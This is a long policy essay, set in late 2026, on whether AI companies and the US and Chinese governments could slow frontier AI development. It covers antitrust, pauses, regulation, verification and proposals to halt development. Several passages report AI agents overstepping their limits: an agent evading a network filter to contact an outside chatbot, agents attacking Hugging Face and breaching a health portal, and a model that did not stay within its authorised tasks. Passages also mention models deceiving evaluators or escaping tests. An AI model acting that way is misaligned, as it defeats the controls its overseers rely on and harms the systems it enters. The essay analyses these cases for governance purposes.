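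Two existing laws come close to what the companies need. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts joint research ventures under the rule of reason and limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would probably not protect a joint slowdown. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, which might cover a warning about a jailbreak but not a promise to delay a training run.

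In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests amending the first law to let companies restrict output when a specific danger appears, such as a model failing a safety test. The restriction would have a time limit, and officials could review it. This exemption would suit a pause after an alarming discovery better than it would suit Amodei's general slowdown, which would have no single trigger or obvious end.

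Officials are mostly unconvinced that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law already allows genuine safety cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, invited companies to bring him specific concerns. Altman said OpenAI could start work on common safety requirements without an exemption.

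Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but saw some value in official guidance. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask it to state in a "business review letter" whether it intends to challenge the plan. This is probably the most practical first step because officials would have to say which kinds of slowdown they would tolerate, though customers could still sue.

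A law ordering every frontier developer to wait 60 days would avoid most of this trouble, because the companies would be obeying the government and wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other. Amodei also wants a law because one developer that ignores safety standards can endanger the public even if the rest follow them.

The American government has shown little interest in such a law. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump calling the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Europe's top competition official thinks competition in AI reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

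### What companies have held back

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed that promise, so it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the coordination problem between Acorn and Birch, a company that expected the other to race would behave the same way. Anyone can read the policy and see what changed, but Anthropic would judge the size of its own lead, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was keeping even the weaker promise.

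Anthropic still held back a model, Mythos, that spring. Amodei later said that the company had withheld it from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but they had to take the company's word for the size of its lead.

Holland & Knight reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next flagship model, Astra. OpenAI says it resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September. OpenAI did not yet have outside evaluators embedded in the company, so only its own staff could confirm what had stopped and for how long.

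OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. This time the company said it was stopping nearly all training and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. A cancelled release is easier to verify than a training pause because customers can see whether a product is on sale, but they can't see whether staff are still using the model.

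OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Shelving a release can protect customers from one model while the company goes on to build the next. By the end of November, OpenAI had rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its "high" level for self-improvement, according to Diario TI.

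Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would be extended if safety work was not far enough along by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was adding more than 100. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic is withholding some frontier models from general release until it can detect misuse better, and that smaller research projects will continue.

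Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month gap. But a delay in pretraining may delay the product by less, since staff can prepare data and improve their methods in the meantime. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November.

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But there is some independent reason to believe Anthropic, because it disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement can bring legal penalties. METR's embedded team could check both dates if Anthropic showed it the training schedule and computer records. The team could then tell the public whether the delay was real without revealing how the new model works.

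### Which rules can stop a model

Most current laws make developers publish information but don't let officials block a model's release. Anthropic supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Amodei describes as transparency legislation.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop or delay a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, for models offered in Europe |
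| California's SB 53 | In force | Not directly; the state can fine companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not directly; it requires disclosure and incident reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Not directly; it requires disclosure and incident reports |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | No; it is voluntary |

The European Commission has the strongest power of this kind. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The threat of losing European customers might persuade a company to delay a release everywhere. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission would find it much harder to stop a training run in California or the internal use of an unreleased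 model.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own published safety framework. A company that promises in its framework to withhold a dangerous model can therefore be fined for releasing it. But the company writes the framework and can leave out any promise it may not want to keep. A $1 million fine is also tiny compared with the revenue from a leading model.

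In the White House Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These could help a company discover that it should stop. For example, an auditor might tell the board that a model's monitors don't work, and the directors could then order a delay. But the Accord gives the government no power to order a delay, and a company can ignore its auditor without breaking any law.

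Amodei's outline would fill the largest gap by letting regulators act before release. Mowshowitz supports most of it but doubts that the tests and audits would have "teeth", since the major developers already test their models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Congressman Greg Casar wants a ban.

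### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. AI companies are well placed to do this, since they understand the technology better than most officials and have plenty of money for lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance.

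The economic reason for suspicion is that a large company can afford rules that would cripple a small one. Suppose testing, evaluators and delays cost each frontier developer $100 million a year. That is about 0.12 percent of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares on 19 November. A challenger with $1 billion would lose a tenth of that sum every year.

The companies also wanted an antitrust exemption so that they could work together. If the existing leaders can keep newcomers out and agree not to outpace each other, they can charge more and spend less on research. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes the chair, Ferguson, warning that the rules these companies want would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". He added that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when they also ask for an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who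 co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

The timing also looks bad. Amodei announced the pretraining delay eleven days after the listing, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. But the rise is weak evidence about motive, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches acknowledges.

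In October, Politico reported on a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk that the model would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic soon said it would revise the part about state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, regardless of what Amodei writes in his essays.

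Amodei's November outline addresses some of these complaints by exempting smaller companies, so a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model would not need an embedded evaluator. This would help most start-ups, but a challenger like the one in the example would still face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. Governments could pay for the testing, or charge each company in proportion to its revenue.

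Companies would also stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. A company seeking protection from lawsuits would want compliance to shield it from liability. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas. This reverses much of the October draft, though it is reasonable to wait and see whether Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the same thing.

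The speed limit is the hardest part of the proposal to explain as regulatory capture. A waiting period most delays the company whose new models speed up research most, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. If its next model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would set it back 30 days, while a rival still using weaker models would lose no time and could catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would have chosen a different rule. It might still accept this one if it expected the other rules to keep new competitors out, so lawmakers should judge each part separately. They could adopt the waiting period and the power to block dangerous models without granting any antitrust exemption.

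## Could the United States and China keep an agreement?

If Congress made every frontier developer wait before using its newest model, the law would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not DeepSeek or Moonshot AI in China. Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps, and companies cannot take that step on behalf of governments. By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but had not agreed to any limits. A stricter agreement would probably last only if each government expected to catch the other cheating in time to respond.

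### A shared danger

Neither government gains if it loses control of an AI system, or if a terrorist uses one to make a virus. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, warns that AI could give small groups abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. It also warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack.

The second fear is realistic. In July, Hugging Face did not know for several days whose AI had attacked it. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing might have had to decide how to respond before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Australia has since said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

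Chinese officials recognise many of the dangers that worry American researchers. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express), the analyst Poe Zhao describes a Chinese framework that lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators, or break out of tests. But the framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers AI to the public, so they might not cover a model that a company trained only for its own use.

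The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also lists loss of control as a catastrophic risk and recommends that countries coordinate verification. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, as well as British academics. But it does not represent any government's position, and it treats crime, false information and attacks on critical systems as more pressing.

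In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) recall that Ronald Reagan once asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries could cooperate against invading aliens, and Gorbachev said they could. Goldstein and Salib think advanced AI puts the United States and China in a similar position. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each government hopes AI will give it an advantage over the other.

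### Fear of falling behind

Goldstein and Salib point out that the country in second place could be annihilated if war broke out after its rival had gained complete military superiority. A country that expected this might attack before its rival gained that superiority. Military planners also want AI for more ordinary reasons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents.

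American export controls add to the mistrust. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the H200, a second-tier model, and they need a licence for it. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened the limits again on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new rule also covers Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries.

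In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, or using the output of American models to train their own. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China called the accusation "groundless" and has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up.

From that point of view, American calls to slow down protect American dominance. Amodei gives this suspicion some support in his essay, where he proposes a slowdown and also says that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. An agreement that froze the present gap would suit the United States better than China. But the suspicion doesn't fit a slowdown by American companies alone, which would help China catch up.

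### What each government says it wants

Before the September summit in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement at the White House that AI development should always be "under human control". The two positions are compatible only if human control requires no new rules.

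The governments also disagree about where their talks should lead. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes him rejecting "a globalist scheme of control".

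Trump's position is unclear. He has promised to oppose any global regulation that would stifle AI, but said in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both he and Xi want regulations.

Beijing's statements are more consistent but also vague. When the two governments first agreed in May to hold talks, the Chinese foreign ministry said they needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not say what China would do if those aims conflicted.

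### What they have agreed so far

| Date and place | What they agreed | Form | What remains undefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024, Lima | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed by Presidents Biden and Xi | How either side could check |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents | A separate text from each government | Which incidents count |
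| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans take part in major military decisions | An oral account by the US Treasury secretary | What "major" and "take part" mean |

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, American and Chinese officials met for a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue under the next American president. The understanding in Lima was narrow but useful. It would rule out a system that launches missiles by itself, but would allow AI to advise the person who decides whether to launch.

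The September texts agree on the main points. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says that the dialogue will cover risks and benefits and that its next round will be in November, while the White House said "by November". But the texts use different names for the subject. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", while the Chinese text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing said only that it respected the American wording. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but in an agreement to limit something, it could lead the two countries to apply different limits.

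Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days to file most reports, which is far too long if the aim is to stop a foreign government from retaliating against an accident.

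Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side of the talks. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

On 20 November, after the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. The omission is striking because, at the same gathering, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin endorsed a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of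 AI military decisions*, 2026).

Even a written version would need more detail. If an AI system proposes 200 targets an hour and an officer must approve each one, the officer is involved in every decision but has only 18 seconds to make it. Liao worries that commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

None of these agreements limits how capable a model can be, how fast a company can develop one, how many chips it can use, or whether AI can build its own successor. None provides for inspections or penalties. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

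Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September result may be close to the most that relations now allow. A modest start has some advantages. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both benefit. Their model is a 1998 arrangement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina likewise calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and would start with shared exercises and safety tests.

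### What inspectors could see

An agreement to slow down AI development would have to limit something that inspectors can measure, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. To check that limit, inspectors would need to know how many chips a country has, where the chips are, whether they are running, and what they are computing.

The first question is easiest to answer where chips cross borders. Few companies can make leading AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Sales and customs records therefore show roughly where many chips go, though smuggling and domestic production leave gaps. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Export controls may therefore leave China with fewer chips for now but make it harder for outsiders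 to count them later.

Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, or about as much as 125,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and detect the heat. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.5 megawatts and could pass for a factory.

Inspectors can tell from power use that the chips are busy, but they can learn little from it about what the chips are doing. The same chips could be training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Inspectors would need access to the machines to tell these uses apart.

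In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance with rules on AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick some chips, compare their fingerprints with the record and rerun short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result. The developer would have to explain any fingerprint that matched nothing in the record.

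This is a research proposal, and it would have to withstand tampering by a government with full control of the machines. Governments can use satellites, electricity data, trade records, spies and whistleblowers today. If both countries let inspectors in, they could also use seals, cameras and surprise visits, as nuclear inspectors do. Few countries are ready for this work. The World Internet Conference report examined 24 countries and found most weaker on verification than on setting up institutions.

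Better algorithms are almost impossible to observe, because a researcher can memorize an idea for training models more cheaply and take it elsewhere. Even METR, which was invited to work inside Anthropic, had to leave much of its evidence out of its public report, and a government would probably guard its military secrets more closely.

### How better algorithms and a large lead change the answer

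Suppose training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips running for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. The table shows how long it would take to train the same model on chips that a government had hidden from inspectors.

| Hidden chips | Present algorithms | 3 times as efficient | 10 times as efficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 25 years | 8 years | 2.5 years |
| 5,000 | 5 years | 20 months | 6 months |
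| 20,000 | 15 months | 5 months | 6 weeks |

With present algorithms, inspectors could miss 5,000 chips without much danger. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, those chips would let a government train the model in six months. (Training would take longer if the chips were at scattered sites, because they would exchange data slowly.) A fixed limit on computing power therefore gets weaker every year, so the agreement would need a technical body that could lower the limit without a new treaty.

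Slow inspections can also make an agreement collapse. In the example of fierce competition based on Fudenberg and Koh, two firms could keep pacing only if neither could hide its progress for more than about five months. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments may be even less patient than firms, because a country that falls behind may fear losing a war rather than just customers.

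A large lead makes cheating less dangerous for the country that is ahead. Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month on the United States every month. If it starts six months behind, it needs a year to catch up, so the United States can accept inspections that take nine months to find a violation. If it starts two months behind, it catches up in four months, before those inspections would find the violation.

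China has the opposite problem. If the United States cheats for a year, a six-month gap becomes a 12-month gap. So a large American lead makes an agreement safer for the United States but riskier for China, which would want faster inspections or something valuable in return. A small lead makes the agreement more equal, but either country could then get ahead by cheating briefly. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks about cooperation.

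### The ozone layer and biological weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. A small number of companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten extra years and later received money to help them switch. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

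The treaty also survived serious cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. The gas had drifted across the border, so scientists could discover the problem without entering a Chinese factory.

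AI meets only some of these conditions. The supply of advanced chips is concentrated, much as the supply of CFCs was. Substitutes are harder to find. Narrow systems like AlphaFold could provide some of the medical benefits of advanced AI with less danger, but no narrow system would fully replace a general one. A secret training run also doesn't release anything into the air that a foreign laboratory can measure.

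The United States could use its controls on chip exports as a trade penalty. But a penalty encourages good behaviour only if it ends when the behaviour improves. The present controls apply whether or not China's models are safe, because they are meant to preserve America's lead. To use them as the Montreal Protocol's members used trade restrictions, Washington would have to offer China better chips if it accepted inspections and kept to the limits. That would be a large concession, and it would give China more computing power to misuse if the agreement broke down.

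The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly an agreement can fail without inspections. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign it when it opened for signature in 1972, and soon afterwards greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin did not admit the leak until 1992.

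The convention had no inspectors of its own. Members could take complaints to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The convention also faced the same difficulty an AI agreement would, because much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, so the lack of inspections may have encouraged the violation as well as hidden it.

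An AI agreement without inspections would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the Montreal Protocol, and the oral understanding in Shenzhen is weaker than either treaty. A limit on very large training runs would be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, because a big data centre is much harder to hide than a fermenter. This advantage would shrink as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for training.

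### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals may restrain each other without a treaty. They expect that if one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. A rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then bomb data centres if those failed. Knowing this, each country would hold back. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

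Deterrence by sabotage is attractive because it requires little trust. China doesn't need to believe an American promise if it can disable an American data centre. The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Goldstein and Salib note that experts dispute whether a country that is behind could use force against the leading country's AI without causing a full-scale conflict.

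A government would also have to know which projects to attack. This is harder than recognizing a nuclear launch, because a bid for dominance may look like any other training run. Suppose that 10 of 200 large projects are bids for dominance, and that spies classify each project correctly 90 percent of the time. They would flag 9 of the 10, but also 19 of the 190 harmless projects. If the government attacked every flagged project, about two thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones.

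The threat could make verification harder too. A country that expects an attack has good reason to put its chips underground or spread them across many sites, where inspectors would also struggle to find them.

### A negotiated slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a slowdown that the United States and China negotiate. A deal like this could limit AI development in both China and the United States, which is ahead, and so give each country what it most needs from the other. Both would have more time to work on alignment and could keep using existing models. MIRI has drafted an agreement that would halt development instead of slowing it.

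The threat of force remains even when governments negotiate. Fudenberg and Koh group Plan A with the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues because in both, the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres helps to sustain cooperation. A treaty could make this threat less dangerous by defining violations in advance and giving the accused government a chance to explain itself. An attack would be a last resort after inspectors had found evidence of a violation, so governments would rely less on spies' guesses.

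The main objection is that the deal needs better verification, and more political will, than either country has now. Each government would have to let inspectors from the other, or people the other trusted, into some of its most valuable facilities. The White House currently rejects even the idea of global governance. The agreement would also have to last until researchers had solved the problems that justified it, and nobody knows how long that would take.

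### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to build advanced AI together. They think disarmament suits AI badly because, while giving up missiles frees money for schools, giving up frontier AI also means giving up new medicines and a richer economy. But a model is software, so sharing it costs its owner almost nothing. If both countries always had the same best model, neither could use it to dominate the other.

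They would merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They reject a simple promise to share models because either country could secretly build a better one and hand over an inferior one. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged lab so that it could pay the best researchers and buy the most computing power. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country that could run only one copy for every 10,000 run by the other would not be an equal partner.

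Under this design, the lab would have no close rival to beat, and so one less reason to skimp on safety. Goldstein and Salib are right that sharing benefits could make restraint more attractive, but they dismiss limits too quickly. A country could delay its most dangerous training runs and still use the models it already has.

The main objection to the joint lab is that each country could also run a secret national lab and give it everything its researchers learned at the shared one. Goldstein and Salib answer that the countries are secure as long as the joint lab remains the best in the world. But to know that it is the best, each country would have to know what the other was hiding, so they would still need inspectors.

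A joint lab might also reach superintelligence sooner than either country alone, because it would have the world's best researchers and largest supply of chips. A flaw in its base model would end up in both countries' systems. Giving both countries equal computing power would also nearly reverse current American policy, which is to give China as little as possible.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Liao expects deadly mistakes with military AI to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

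This view has some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, and the Soviet Union signed it. The AI incident channel came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, though the two governments had already discussed a dialogue in May.

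But a crisis can also make people lie. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people and led to a cover-up instead of inspections. If an AI system caused a blackout in Shanghai, Chinese leaders might blame the United States and speed up their own programme. Their response would depend largely on whether they could quickly establish that it was an accident, which is a good reason to have a working incident channel beforehand. And if the first serious crisis were an irreversible loss of control, it would be too late for an agreement.

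The Montreal Protocol suggests that governments don't always need a disaster before they agree to act. They signed it two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, and before the hole had caused deaths on a large scale. They had a clear measurement, an industry that could foresee replacing the chemicals, and years of earlier talks. The American and Chinese governments have no comparable evidence of danger from AI that both accept. Shared safety tests, of the kind Bessent said he expected, might eventually provide it if researchers in both countries ran the same test and got the same alarming result.

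Some preparation could start now without any agreement to slow down. The two governments could define an incident, name the officials each side would call, and practise with a made-up case in which an AI agent from one country hacks a hospital in the other. Their engineers could also test ways of checking chips on machines that neither side considers secret. A frightened government may be willing to sign an agreement within weeks, but it can't train inspectors or design tamper-proof chips that quickly.

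## Would it be better to stop?

A negotiated slowdown would still let developers build superintelligence once safety work had caught up. MIRI wants governments to halt the work worldwide, perhaps for decades. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar want the United States to ban superintelligence permanently. Anyone who favours stopping has to weigh the deaths that cures from AI might have prevented.

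### Telling the companies no

Yudkowsky and Soares distrust any plan that needs the consent of AI companies. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to their book, they caution officials against plans that involve negotiating with the companies. They think a plan that fails if Sam Altman refuses to take part is not a real plan.

They argue that no chief executive can stop the race. If Altman tried to close OpenAI, his colleagues and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If he succeeded, another company would carry on. Based on public reports and their own dealings, they also say that most of these executives are not honest enough to make deals with. They make a partial exception for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but with little confidence. They would rather officials consulted experts on chips, data centres and foreign compliance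 instead.

The point about power is sound, but it supports any law that binds every company, including the one Amodei says he wants. The warning about negotiating would go too far if it meant ignoring what the companies know, because a regulator can demand documents and question engineers without giving their employer a veto. MIRI has a stronger case against the veto itself, since Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government halt a model only in extreme cases.

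### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI describe what a worldwide halt would involve. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, a developer elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. So they want nearly every country to join.

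The United States and China would run the agreement through a council, and each would have a veto. They would attract other countries with security and access to approved AI, or pressure them with sanctions. The main limits are on the number of floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) that a computer performs during training.

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
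| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that brings superintelligence closer | Banned |
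| Using existing models | Allowed |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale without a special exemption. Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

The research ban is meant to keep better algorithms from undermining the other limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 2.7 × 10²⁵ achieve today. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could check on them through interviews,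 whistleblowers and spying.

Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. If a government tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The halt would last until the danger had passed, which might require researchers to have solved alignment problems reliably for several years. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will to sign such an agreement now, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

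### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need government approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

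The bill's definition of superintelligence has changed. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition would permanently ban advanced AI as well. The September version, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A system about as good as a skilled person might therefore be legal once the temporary pause ended.

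Under either definition, a developer would struggle to know in advance whether a planned model would be illegal. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they count operations because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

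The bill would bind only developers under American law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements. MIRI estimates that a ban without such an agreement would gain about six months. Even such a ban is unlikely soon, since Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

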